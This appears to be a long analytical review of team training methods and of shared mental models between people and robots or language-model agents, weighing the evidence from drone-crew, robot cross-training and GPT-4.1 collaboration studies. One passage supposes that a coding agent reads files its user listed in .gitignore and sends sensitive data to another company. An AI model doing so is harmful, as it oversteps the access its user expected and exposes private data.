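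The more accurate models may have produced the better results, but *Guided team self-correction* did not show that the teams whose models improved were also the ones that performed better. The two findings come from different groups of teams, 25 in the first study and only 13 in the second. The guided debriefs also differed from the usual ones because they were organised around an expert model of teamwork and gave members a larger part in the discussion. Either difference alone might explain the results.

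*A Team Training Field Research Study* compared three specially trained army squads with four others. In the review after one exercise, the trained squads showed 80% of the behaviours the researchers looked for, compared with about 38% for the others. After the next exercise, the figures were 88% and 45%. The trained squads also did more of what they should when treating casualties. But there were only seven squads, so one unusually good squad could account for much of the difference.

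These debriefs have a practical advantage over cross-training. Teams that hold exercises usually discuss them afterwards anyway, so improving the discussion adds little training time.

### Disrupting drone crews on purpose

In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen assigned 26 teams to cross-training, procedural training or perturbation training on a simulated drone task. Each team flew nine missions, with a break of 8 to 10 weeks partway through. Three of the missions were critical tests that put the team in a novel situation. The researchers measured performance, how quickly teams responded to the unexpected events and how much knowledge their members shared.

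While the perturbation crews were still learning the task, trainers cut communication links without warning to limit how members could interact. These crews significantly outperformed the other two groups on two of the three critical tests. The cross-trained crews had the highest average on the remaining test, and their shared teamwork knowledge increased significantly. The crews given procedural training were the least adaptive.

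The evidence that perturbation training did best in two tests is stronger than the evidence that cross-training did best in one, because the paper's summary reports only that the cross-trained crews had the highest average in that test, not that the difference was significant. If the three methods were equally good and the tests were independent, each group would have about a 70% chance of coming first at least once. With eight or nine crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for cross-training.

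The tests also suited perturbation training, because they measured how well crews coped with the unexpected, and these crews had practised coping with disruption. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen think the method works because of this match, since it gives crews as much variety in training as they will need later. That is a sensible way to prepare for surprises, but the critical tests do not show which crews would do best on a month of ordinary missions, where the procedural crews might have had an advantage.

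### Why more shared knowledge did not always help

The cross-trained crews gained shared knowledge of teamwork but still performed worse on two of the three tests than crews that had practised under disruption. This is some evidence against the proposal that cross-training improves performance by building shared knowledge, and it fits the view that a team's cognition lies in how its members interact.

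If the link between the navigator and the pilot fails as the aircraft approaches a target, a cross-trained navigator knows that the pilot needs the altitude limits now, but may not know how else to send them. A crew that has trained with the link broken has already tried sending the limits through the photographer, and knows that this takes longer and that the photographer has to stop adjusting the camera to relay them.

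Defenders of shared knowledge could reply that perturbation training also works by giving members shared knowledge, in this case strategic knowledge about what to do when the plan fails. The researchers would have missed it because they tested knowledge of who normally sends what to whom. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it does show that a rise in the usual measures of shared teamwork knowledge doesn't reliably mean a team will adapt.

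*Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* (Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) offers a different explanation, treating a team as a system that gradually settles into a stable pattern of behaviour. A disturbance has a large effect while the pattern is forming but little once it is established. If so, trainers should disrupt a crew early. A crew that has passed information the same way for a year will probably return to that habit as soon as a broken communication link is restored.

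The same paper describes an experiment that separates knowing a job from doing it together. Participants who were expert at tying their own shoelaces tied them in pairs, each using one hand to control one lace. Everyone already knew both halves of the task, so cross-training would have taught them nothing, but the pairs still needed about 20 attempts to approach the speed of one person working alone. The partners' hands tended to move in time with each other, and the more they did so, the longer the knot took.

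Tying a knot is an extreme case because it depends on fine movements that people can't easily describe. Drone crews coordinate mostly by sending messages, and a navigator can put what the pilot needs into words. But the experiment shows how people could understand each other's jobs completely and still need practice as a team.

### What cross-training costs

The time needed for full cross-training rises quickly with the size of the team. In a team of n people with different jobs, each person has to learn n − 1 other jobs, which makes n(n − 1) lessons in total. If each lesson takes two hours, a team of three needs 12 person-hours, a team of five needs 40 and a team of ten needs 180. A trainer can reduce this by teaching each person only what they need to know about the other jobs. A navigator, for example, may need to know a good deal about the pilot's job but hardly anything about operating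 the camera.

Those hours also delay people in learning their own jobs, as they did for the naval surveillance teams. Johnsen and colleagues describe cross-training as rotation after training in one's own role, which should limit the delay.

Some jobs are too specialised to swap. A nurse can't perform an operation to learn the surgeon's job, and a surgeon who takes the nurse's place for a day learns only the simpler parts of the work. Hospitals can use shallower forms of cross-training instead. A surgeon can explain which instruments a procedure requires and when, and a nurse can watch several operations before assisting at one. This could teach the nurse to have the next instrument ready, although results from drone crews and student teams don't show how well it works in an operating theatre.

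The alternatives also have drawbacks. Trainers can cut a drone crew's communication link in a simulator but not during a real operation. Guided self-correction needs a facilitator who knows what good teamwork looks like. Procedural training is comparatively simple, and it may be enough for a team that does the same thing every day and rarely faces surprises.

### When to choose cross-training

Cross-training makes the most sense for small teams whose members may have to take over one another's work. If the navigator in a three-person crew falls ill on a long deployment, the crew can't bring in a replacement, and the mission may depend on the photographer having learned to navigate. The jobs also have to be simple enough for a second person to learn to a useful standard, and members need occasional practice to maintain it.

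Cross-training is also reasonable where people make mistakes because they don't know each other's jobs. If a navigator sends the limits late because nobody explained the climb, an hour in the pilot's seat is a good way to teach them about the pilot's job. Practising under a heavy workload would probably help more if the navigator understands the climb but forgets the pilot when the mission gets busy.

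Johnsen and colleagues suggest cross-training for ambulance crews and their dispatchers, and advise trainers to decide which kind of shared knowledge a team lacks before choosing a method. Riding along for a shift could teach a dispatcher how long it takes to carry a patient down four flights of stairs, but it will not stop the dispatcher and crew from talking at once over the radio.

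## Can a machine share a mental model with people?

Whether a machine can share a mental model depends on what "share" means. An agent can store facts about a task and its teammates and give the same answers a person would, which some definitions count as sharing. But the person may still misunderstand the agent, and the two can get in each other's way even when both are well informed. Language-model agents, which work in ordinary language, can store facts and answer questions much more easily. The evidence so far suggests that they are weaker at checking whether they and their partner have understood each other.

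### Three things that can go wrong

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and compatible actions. For a mixed team, this gives three separate questions:

1. Does the person have a good model of the agent?
2. Does the agent have a usable representation of the person and the task?
3. Do the two lead to compatible actions?

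Suppose a program flies the drone and a person navigates. The navigator wrongly believes the program can see the map, and sends the altitude limits only because a checklist requires it. The program has the right information, so the drone climbs on time, and nobody discovers the mistake until the crew stops using the checklist.

On another crew, the navigator understands the program well, but the program has no record of how busy the navigator is or what the navigator still has to send. The navigator makes up for this by sending every limit early, in a single message. The crew gets its photographs, but the navigator does all the adapting.

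Coordination can also fail when each side has accurate information about what the other can do, because that information doesn't settle who will do a task this time. For example, the navigator knows that the program can look up altitude limits, and the program has a correct record that the navigator can send them. When a new target appears, each leaves the job to the other, and the aircraft arrives too low.

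The first two crews would get full marks for performance, so a good score doesn't show that a person and an agent understand each other. Researchers have to examine the person and the agent separately, using different methods. A navigator can fill in a rating grid, while an engineer may be able to read a program's stored information directly.

### Teammate or tool?

Part of the dispute is about what a teammate has to be. Shneiderman objected that the word "teammate" raises false expectations. *Cybernetic Models of Existing and Proposed Human-Robot Interaction Structures* repeats a similar complaint by Groom and Nass (2007), that the "robot teammate" became a guiding research goal before anyone had properly considered what people in such teams need and expect.

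A deeper objection is that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. A human pilot who agrees to wait for the navigator's limits understands why waiting matters, and will be embarrassed if breaking that promise makes the crew miss the photograph. A robot with no such understanding and nothing to lose may prove untrustworthy, and people may reject it as a teammate.

Nass had earlier helped produce evidence for the other side. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes an experiment with 56 people, in which those who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to see themselves as part of a team with it. This shows how readily people accept a machine as a teammate, but not that the machine understands anything about them. Critics of the word "teammate" could cite the result as a reason for concern.

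Many engineers ask instead what a machine must do to be a good team player. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that people must be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, also require that partners can predict each other and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. A companion chapter, *Common ground and coordination in joint activity*, adds that each partner shares responsibility for repairing common ground when it breaks down.

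People who prefer "tool" can accept most of this list, because a navigator also needs to see what a tool is about to do and be able to stop it. The disagreement is sharpest over repair. If the altitude limit is missing, should the program notice and ask, or should the navigator always have to check? Calling the program a teammate suggests that it will ask, which misleads the navigator if it doesn't.

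There are also arguments for encouraging people to treat agents as partners. Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024), in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams*, argue that people need to be able to include agents as team members in their mental models of teamwork. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite work by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they thought their partner was an AI. A navigator who regards the program as only a tool may therefore put up with errors that a quick correction would fix. Both views have merit, and the choice between "tool" and "partner" probably depends on whether the particular agent can help repair misunderstandings.

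### Sharing as giving the same answers

Defining sharing by what a machine can answer is one way to avoid arguing about its inner life. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, start with a model and a set of questions relevant to the team's work. The team shares the model to extent θ if every member's own model covers all the questions and agrees with the original model's answers at least to that extent.

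Suppose a mission plan answers ten questions, such as which target comes next and who sends the altitude. The navigator gives the plan's answer to nine of them and the pilot program to eight. The crew then shares the plan to extent 0.8, the lower of the two scores. If the navigator and the program miss different questions, they agree with each other on only seven. So when the model is a correct plan, the definition is closer to what this field calls accuracy than to similarity.

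The set of questions also deals with a problem in measuring human specialists, whose harmless differences would otherwise count as disagreement. A navigator and a pilot program don't need to agree about engine temperature if the navigator never uses it. Someone still has to choose the questions, and the right choice depends on the task. Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk propose criteria for how much knowledge a team should share, what that knowledge should cover and which members need it.

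Jonker and others tested this with teams of three software agents that had to collect coloured blocks in a set order. The agents finished fastest when they exchanged both what they had seen and what they intended to do. Exchanging only one of the two made much less difference, and none when all six blocks had to be different colours. No people took part in this small pilot, so it provides little evidence about teams that combine people and agents.

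By this definition, a machine can clearly share a mental model. A critic could reply that a lookup table would also meet it. That may not matter while the questions are predictable, but a crew also needs its members to cope with situations nobody anticipated.

### What a robot stores and how it updates it

Some researchers have written out in full what an agent would need to represent. Lindley and colleagues give the example of Scheutz and others (2017), whose framework makes goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs explicit. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, built a working version for two simulated robots that repair tubes in the three wings of a spacecraft. The robots' software stores several kinds of entry:

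| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts about the task | The first tube on the left in wing Alpha is damaged and switched on |
| Capabilities | Robot One can monitor wing Alpha, and can detect that a tube is off when it is at that tube |
| Beliefs and goals | Robot Two is in wing Beta, and Robot One has the goal of repairing a tube |
| Actions | To repair a tube, a robot must be at it, and the tube must be damaged and off. Afterwards, the tube is no longer damaged |
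| Obligations and roles | The human outranks both robots, so a robot must accept an order if it is available to carry it out |

Rules keep these entries up to date. Suppose the human sends Robot One to wing Alpha:

1. The human outranks Robot One, which is not busy with a repair, so the software accepts the order and records a new goal.
2. From that goal, another rule infers that Robot One is moving to Alpha.
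3. When the robot arrives, the software deletes "moving to Alpha" and adds "at Alpha".
4. When Robot Two next needs somewhere to go, its software looks for a wing without a robot in it and rules out Alpha.

The last step works only if Robot Two's software has the new entry. Gervits and colleagues therefore tested robots that shared one knowledge base against robots that each had their own. Each participant worked with two robots in virtual reality. Their main job was to mark landmarks on a map as a rover reported them, but tubes kept failing, and the participant had to switch off each damaged tube so that a robot could repair it.

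Participants whose robots had a common knowledge base scored 81% on the map task, compared with 63% for those whose robots had separate ones. Their teams also repaired more of the damaged tubes (54%, compared with 35%) and kept the task going for longer (689 seconds, compared with 516). Robots with separate knowledge bases were more likely to end up in the same wing, or to spend half a minute travelling to a wing the other had just dealt with. Participants could have prevented this by telling each robot what the other was doing, but they generally didn't. Both groups reported about the same workload.

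The improvement is large, but the experiment was small, and the researchers analysed only 26 of the 36 participants. They excluded eight who had scored zero on the map task or whose session had ended almost as early as possible. Excluding people for poor results can bias the comparison. The robots with separate knowledge bases also could not send each other messages, so the experiment shows only that sharing information is better than not sharing it. An ordinary radio link between the robots might have worked as well as a shared knowledge base.

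The robots in Gervits and colleagues' study shared a model with each other but not with the person. The researchers left the human's knowledge and goals out of the software and described them as a topic for future work. The software recorded that the human was in charge, but not whether the human knew that a tube had failed. Robots can build a representation of a person by working with that person, as they did in the role-swapping experiments.

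### Knowing where the agent goes wrong

Researchers have paid more attention to whether people understand the machine. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Bansal and others provided an early demonstration in 2019 that decisions can improve when people understand an AI's reasoning, especially when they know where it makes errors.

Suppose a program helps the drone's photographer to identify 100 targets, of which 80 are in sunlight and 20 in shadow. The program identifies all 80 in sunlight but only 10 in shadow. The photographer, working alone, gets 85% of each kind right. These invented numbers give very different results depending on what the photographer believes about the program:

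| What the photographer does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 85 |
| Always accepts its answer | 90 |
| Accepts it in sunlight and decides alone in shadow | 97 |
| Accepts it in shadow and decides alone in sunlight | 78 |

The same person and program can do better together than either would alone, or worse than both. Improving the program can also make the team worse for a while. Suppose an update raises the program's score to 95, with 76 correct in sunlight and 19 in shadow. If the photographer still decides alone in shadow, the team now gets 76 + 17 = 93, down from 97, and the photographer has to learn the program's weaknesses again.

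Poelitz and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others (2024), which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, particularly when making decisions. This could be because people misjudge when to rely on the AI, but the result doesn't show that. Explanations of an AI's reasoning can help, but how much they help depends on the user's expertise and how much else the user has to think about.

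When an agent acts on its own, a person's mistaken beliefs about it can lead to something worse than a wrong answer. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a programmer who lists private files in a ".gitignore" file, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The programmer assumes that a coding agent can't read those files either. If that is wrong, the agent may send sensitive data to another company. Sanchez and colleagues also point out that researchers study people's models of AI with interviews, drawings, prediction tests and other methods that rest on different assumptions, so their results are hard to compare.

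Better explanations also help only the human side. Lindley and colleagues point out that the person often learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. Citing a theoretical review by Andrews and others (2023), they add that knowledge of the team now has to include what its agents can do.

### Do language models check that they have understood?

A language-model agent can discuss the task in ordinary language, which should make common ground easier to build, and it doesn't need an engineer to write an entry for every tube. But when people talk, they also ask what the other person means, confirm that they have understood and correct misunderstandings. Shaikh and others (2024), whom Lindley and colleagues cite, found that language models did this less often than people and seemed to presume common ground. For example, if a navigator has mentioned two altitudes and then writes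 "same altitude as before", a model might pick one, whereas a human pilot would probably ask which one.

Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and describes it to a Worker, who must find those pieces among 24 and put them in place. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with the language model GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's board.

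The pairs with GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, as human pairs had in earlier research. Without that view, human pairs normally talk more and ask more questions to compensate, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and corrections. When one person asked whether a piece was in the right place, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight to the next instruction. Another person had to request the same rotation of the same piece in two successive puzzles.

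The pairs also did not get more accurate with practice. Some people adapted by adopting the model's identification numbers for the pieces, but the model kept repeating long descriptions even once shorter ones would have been enough. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply only to GPT-4.1, which was already an old model when they published. They compared their results with earlier studies of human pairs instead of testing their own, so some of the differences could come from the text chat or the design of the puzzle.

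Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, tested newer models on a different skill, working out what a person is thinking. In 25 pairs of people, a Guide described a route on a map and a Follower tried to draw it. Afterwards, the participants labelled each of their actions with how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner had understood, and why they took it. The researchers gave language models each session's history, including earlier labels, and asked them to predict the next ones. The table shows the range for four models with no special training for the task, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The last column shows how often people chose the most common label.

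| What the models had to predict | Correct for Guides | Correct for Followers | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's goal | 35–56% | 64–75% | 57% |
| Partner's understanding | 34–58% | 67–76% | 65% |
| Person's own reasoning | 23–32% | 52–60% | 42% |

Always guessing the most common label would have done slightly worse than the models for Followers but better than all of them for Guides. This comparison is rough because the last column averages the test sessions and combines both roles. Still, the models seem to have inferred little about what the Guides were thinking. Guides could only send messages, so much of their planning left no trace in the record. The models were also predicting from a record of other people's work, whereas an agent on the team can ask its partner.

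### Plans that outlive their meaning

Agents that work on a project for days or weeks often rely on written goals, plans and instructions, which in principle give people and agents the same information. But according to Lindley and colleagues, Gloaguen and others (2026) found that context files, which give an agent background on a project, raised the cost of running it and did not generally improve its success. Lindley and colleagues conclude that representing context is necessary but not sufficient. The result supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but hardly shows that the files were necessary.

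Their own concern is that a file can stay the same while its meaning changes. Suppose the drone crew's plan lists a bridge as the first target. The crew later decides that the bridge no longer matters, but nobody edits the plan, so the agent reads it and flies to the bridge. The plan accurately records what the crew once wanted, and the agent has interpreted it correctly. But the agent lacks the plan's current status, such as whether the crew still intends to follow it, has replaced it or ever fully agreed on it.

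Lindley and colleagues base this argument on two research teams and on their own experience sharing a collection of files with agents. Their collection grew to include 186 meeting transcripts, while the goals and specifications that guided the agents often stayed the same. In one of the two research teams, an agent asked structured questions before starting work, and three people gave three different answers to the same question, which exposed a disagreement that the team could then settle. But later discussions did not always reach the files, so the agents could miss the reasons behind a decision.

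These cases make the problem believable but don't show how common or harmful it is. Lindley and colleagues, who have not yet tested their proposed remedies, suggest that systems should prompt people to check a plan's status when a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. At the drone station, an agent might ask before using the last of its fuel to reach the bridge, but not before every turn, because asking every time would bring back the interruptions that shared mental models are supposed to prevent.

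### Do current models answer the older objections?

Language models weaken the objection that machines can't represent a shared task or a partner's intentions. The spacecraft robots could use only the kinds of entry that their engineers had defined, while a language model can answer questions about plans and roles that are new to it. Training can also reduce some of these models' weaknesses. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a small model trained on the other sessions predicted Followers' views of the team's goal and of their partner with 81–88% accuracy, although it was no better than the untrained models at predicting Guides' views. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Wu and others (2025) in which collaboration improved after researchers adapted models to do more to establish common ground.

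None of these experiments tests whether a machine has a sense of self. Anyone who thinks a teammate must have one can accept all the results and still refuse to call a machine a teammate. For coordination, Klein and colleagues' requirements seem more useful, because a crew can check whether an agent is predictable, accepts correction and speaks up when something is missing. GPT-4.1 often failed to do its share of the repair. Newer models may do better, but higher scores on tasks an agent completes alone would not show that.

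Language models also make it harder to check what information an agent is acting on. An engineer can look up Robot Two's position in Robot One's software, but it is difficult to know which of hundreds of stored documents are influencing a language model's next action. A fluent summary of the plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. A crew could test this by changing the order of two targets in conversation, leaving the old plan on file, and watching which target the agent flies to first.

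## What happened when people and robots swapped roles in training?

In the main experiment, people and robots that swapped roles in training later worked together more smoothly than pairs in which the person trained the robot with rewards. The reason is less clear. According to the theory of cross-training, the improvement would come from the person learning something about the robot's job. But swapping roles also showed the robot what its partner wanted, which could explain the whole improvement.

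Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) modelled their method in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* on positional rotation in human teams. In their task, a person puts screws into three positions on a workbench and an industrial robot called Abbie drills each one. Some people want each screw drilled before they place the next, while others prefer to place all three first.

### The robot's model of the task

The robot's knowledge takes the form of a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing decisions whose results are partly uncertain. It has four parts:

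- The states are the possible conditions of the workbench. If each position can be empty, hold a screw or hold a drilled screw, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.
- The actions are what the robot can do, such as drill the left screw or wait.
- The transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), give the chance that the bench goes from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a. The uncertainty comes from the person, who might place either of the remaining screws next.
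- The rewards, R(s, a), are numbers for how desirable each action is in each state.

A policy assigns one action to every state, and the best policy yields the most reward over time. Nikolaidis and Shah treat the policy as the robot's own role and the transition probabilities as its knowledge of the person's role. The transition probabilities are therefore the robot's version of interpositional knowledge.

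Training alternates between two phases in a virtual workshop. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills, as they will in the real task. The robot's program counts what the person does and updates the transition probabilities. In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places screws. Each time the person chooses a drilling action a in state s, the program adds a fixed amount r to its reward:

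R(s, a) = R(s, a) + r

The program then calculates a new policy from the updated probabilities and rewards.

### One round of training

In an example with invented numbers, a participant wants the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, from left to right, but the robot's initial policy is to wait until all three screws are in place.

1. In the forward phase, the participant places the left screw. The robot waits, and the participant places the middle one.
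2. The program had started with two imaginary observations of this situation, one in which the person placed the middle screw next and one in which they placed the right screw. It now has two observations out of three for the middle screw, so its estimate rises from 50% to 67%.
3. In the rotation phase, the robot places the left screw and the participant drills it at once. Drilling in this state had a reward of 0 and waiting had a reward of 1. With r = 5, drilling now has a reward of 5.
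4. The program calculates the value of each action by adding its reward to 0.9 times the average value of the states it could lead to. If that average is 10 for both actions, waiting is worth 1 + 9 = 10 and drilling is worth 5 + 9 = 14. In the next forward phase, the robot drills the left screw immediately.

The participant has shown the robot what to do by doing it. They have also had some practice at drilling, but the program doesn't record what, if anything, they learned from it.

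### Two measures of a shared model

After training, participants chose the drilling action they wanted from the robot at each stage of the task. The first measure is the share of these choices that matched the robot's policy. If the robot would drill two of the three screws when the participant wanted, the share is 0.67.

This measures how well the robot's plan fits the person's wishes, not how well the person understands the robot. A participant who knew the robot would wait until the end would score badly if they disliked that, while someone with no idea what the robot would do could score perfectly if it had learned the order they preferred.

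The second measure, the entropy rate, describes how uncertain the robot is about the person's next action. If the robot's model gives two possible actions a 50% chance each, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it gives one action 90% and the other 10%, the uncertainty is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The entropy rate averages this over the states, weighting each state by how often it comes up. If half the person's choices are 50/50 and half are 90/10, the rate is about 0.73 bits.

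The entropy rate can fall even if the person has not become more predictable. Nikolaidis and Shah calculated the rate for the robot actions that the participant preferred, but the program can learn how a participant responds to an action only if the robot takes it. If the robot keeps waiting when the participant wants it to drill, the estimate for what happens after drilling stays at its starting value, however predictable the participant is. A robot that learns the participant's preference sooner therefore tends to have a lower entropy rate.

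### What the experiment found

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT and randomly assigned them to two kinds of training. One group swapped roles with the robot, while the other always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with the real robot, each in their usual role.

| | Swapped roles | Assigned rewards |
|---|---|---|
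| Overlap between preferred and actual robot actions | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person was idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot was idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "Performed her role exactly according to my preference" (1–5) | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| "Abbie is trustworthy" (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.00 |

Among the 28 participants whose preferences stayed the same throughout, the entropy rate also fell further in the group that swapped roles. All these differences were statistically significant. Both groups felt about equally comfortable working close to the robot, although some people in the reward group stood back while it was moving.

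The pairs that had swapped roles spent 71% more time moving at the same time than the reward group did. Nikolaidis and Shah also report that people who had swapped roles spent 41% less time idle, but they divided the difference by the shorter idle time. Dividing it by the reward group's idle time of 10.17 seconds gives a reduction of 29%.

The three times in the table come from only 20 people, all of whom preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. This restriction makes sense, because people who want to finish placing screws before any drilling starts will choose to move at the same time as the robot less often. But it leaves about ten people in each group, if the split was roughly even. The p-values were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04, so the evidence for each difference is fairly weak.

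Teams that spent more time moving together did not necessarily finish sooner. Nikolaidis and Shah did not assess completion time, because it depended heavily on how each person liked to do the task. They also could not measure training time reliably, since participants often stopped to talk to the experimenters, but swapping roles seemed to take slightly longer. If it did, part of the benefit could come from extra practice.

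The experimenters also deliberately started each robot with a policy that clearly differed from its partner's preference. This left the robot something to learn under either method, but it probably made the difference between the methods larger than it would be for a robot that started with a sensible guess. They did not vary workload, so the experiment can't test the prediction that shared mental models matter most when a team is busy.

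### Who did the learning?

Shah told MIT News that a person who swaps roles can adapt to the robot's capabilities and learn what it is likely to do. She thought this adaptation produced the better performance. Her hypothesis is reasonable, and it fits one observation from the reward group, where some people stood idle because they were unsure what the robot would do next. People who had done the drilling themselves might have had a better idea.

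But other people stood idle because the robot had learned the wrong order and was making them wait. And the two groups differed in at least three ways:

| | Swapped roles | Assigned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What the person practised | Placing and drilling | Placing only |
| What the robot learned from | Examples of the drilling the person wanted | Ratings of its own drilling |
| How the program chose actions | It planned ahead with a model of the person | It learned the value of actions from ratings, without such a model |

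Only the first row concerns what the person might have learned about the robot's job. The other two rows describe things that would help the robot even if the person learned nothing.

An example is usually more informative than a rating. When three screws are in place, the robot can drill one of them or wait. If it drills the right-hand screw and the person rates that as bad, the person could have wanted any of the other three options. If the person drills the left-hand screw in the rotation phase, that action immediately shows which option they wanted.

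The participants' preferences also suggest that the robots did most of the adapting. Every robot began with a policy that conflicted with its partner's preference, and 28 of the 36 people never changed theirs. If one of those 28 came to agree with their robot, the robot must have changed its policy. People could still have learned how long drilling takes while keeping the same preferred order. But Nikolaidis and Shah did not test what people knew about drilling, so they did not measure the first step in the theory, whether cross-training gave people interpositional knowledge.

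Describing the experiment as robot adaptation, in which the person leads and the robot learns to assist, fits the evidence better than describing it as a two-way process. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) classify it as robot adaptation when summarizing their later work in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. The 2013 paper, however, presents cross-training as a two-way process, and *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) repeats that description.

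A third group could distinguish between the explanations. Its members would only place screws, but their robots would learn from the drilling of other people with the same preference. If these pairs worked as smoothly as the ones that swapped roles, the robot's learning would account for the benefit. If they did worse despite having equally good robots, doing the robot's job must have taught people something useful.

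### Earlier and later versions

An earlier study, *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012), compared the two kinds of training entirely in a virtual environment. As in the 2013 experiment, role swapping made the robot's model converge better, and participants felt more strongly that the robot did what they preferred. The 2013 experiment added a physical robot.

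In the master's thesis *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, Nikolaidis (2014) found that the policies robots learned through this method were not robust when people changed their behaviour after training. In the drilling task, for example, a participant who always started on the left in training might later start on the right, which puts the bench in states where nobody has shown the robot what to do. The thesis proposes a robot that treats the person's preference as unknown and keeps inferring it from what the person does.

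The journal version, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), again compares role swapping with reinforcement learning and reports better team performance and more trust with role swapping. It also discusses using the robot's uncertainty to detect human errors. In the 2013 data, participants who changed their preference during cross-training had a significantly different entropy rate from those who kept it. A sudden rise in uncertainty could therefore warn the robot that its partner has made a mistake or is trying something new.

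These publications overlap in their researchers, their method and at least some of their data, so they don't amount to several independent tests.

The method is also hard to extend to larger tasks. With ten screw positions instead of three, the bench would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and one run through the task would visit at most 21 of them. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that complex tasks would need a tedious number of training rounds. But they noticed that people tend to follow a few main strategies even when many are possible. A robot can learn these strategies in advance from other people and then only has to identify which one its new partner is using.

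### Practising with disruptions instead

Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, tried another method taken from research on human teams, one that doesn't require anyone to learn another job. A person and a robot had to put out fires in a row of five houses. At each step, they had ten seconds to exchange suggestions and decide which fires to tackle. Wind made the fires spread, and dry conditions made houses burn down sooner.

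Thirty-six people trained with a simulated robot for six rounds. One group practised in the same calm, damp conditions every time. The other two groups practised three versions of the task twice each: calm and damp, windy, and dry. In one of these two groups, the robot used a standard algorithm that kept revising a single set of values as conditions changed. In the other, it used the researchers' own algorithm, AdaPT, which stores a separate strategy for each version and draws on all of them in a new situation.

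All three groups then faced three tests:

| Test conditions | AdaPT against the standard algorithm, both with varied practice | AdaPT with varied practice against the standard algorithm with repeated practice |
|---|---|---|
| No wind, not dry | AdaPT significantly better | No significant difference |
| Light wind, very dry | No significant difference | AdaPT significantly better |
| Strong wind, slightly dry | AdaPT significantly better | AdaPT better on average, but not significantly |

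The first comparison is more informative because people in both groups had practised under the same varied conditions, so the difference must come from their robots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that people can't make up for a robot that learns badly. This makes it more plausible that the robot's learning also explains much of the benefit in the drilling experiment.

The second comparison is less clear because the groups differed both in what people practised and in how their robots learned. Comparing the two groups whose robots used the standard algorithm would have tested whether varied practice helps people, but the researchers don't report that comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a robot with a suitable algorithm can benefit from varied practice, but not that the people benefited.

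Another 12 people trained with AdaPT in simulation and then did the tests with a physical robot. On average, they scored slightly higher than those who stayed in simulation, but the difference was not significant. The comparison was small, but it gave no sign that virtual training leaves people unprepared for a real robot.

### When the robot knows a better way

Cross-training teaches the robot to do what the person wants, so the pair can agree completely on a poor plan, just as a human crew can share a mistaken model. Nikolaidis's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), describes robots that try to change the person's mind but give way if the person resists.

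His main example is a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door or faces away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot can see the exit. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

The robot's program assumes that each person has some fixed probability of switching to the robot's strategy after seeing it, and it estimates this probability as they work. The possible values are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If all five are equally likely at first, the average is 50%. A refusal rules out 100% and makes the lower values more likely, so the average falls to 25% after one refusal and about 17% after two. After enough refusals, the robot does better to give in and turn the table the person's way.

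Nikolaidis tested this online with 69 people, who chose directions by clicking buttons and watched videos of the table turning. The experimenters nudged them towards the worse direction by telling them the table was already slightly turned that way. One group worked with the adaptive robot, a second swapped roles with a robot during training, and a third worked with a robot that never gave in. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people switched to the better direction, compared with 26% after cross-training. People also rated the adaptive robot more trustworthy than the one that never gave in.

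The comparison is somewhat unfair to cross-training. Once a person has shown the robot which way to turn the table, the robot turns it that way, and the person has little reason to change. The 26% therefore partly reflects cross-training working as intended. The adaptive robot also had an advantage because its designers had programmed in which direction was better. In many real tasks, there may be no better option to program in, as with the order in which a mechanic likes to work.

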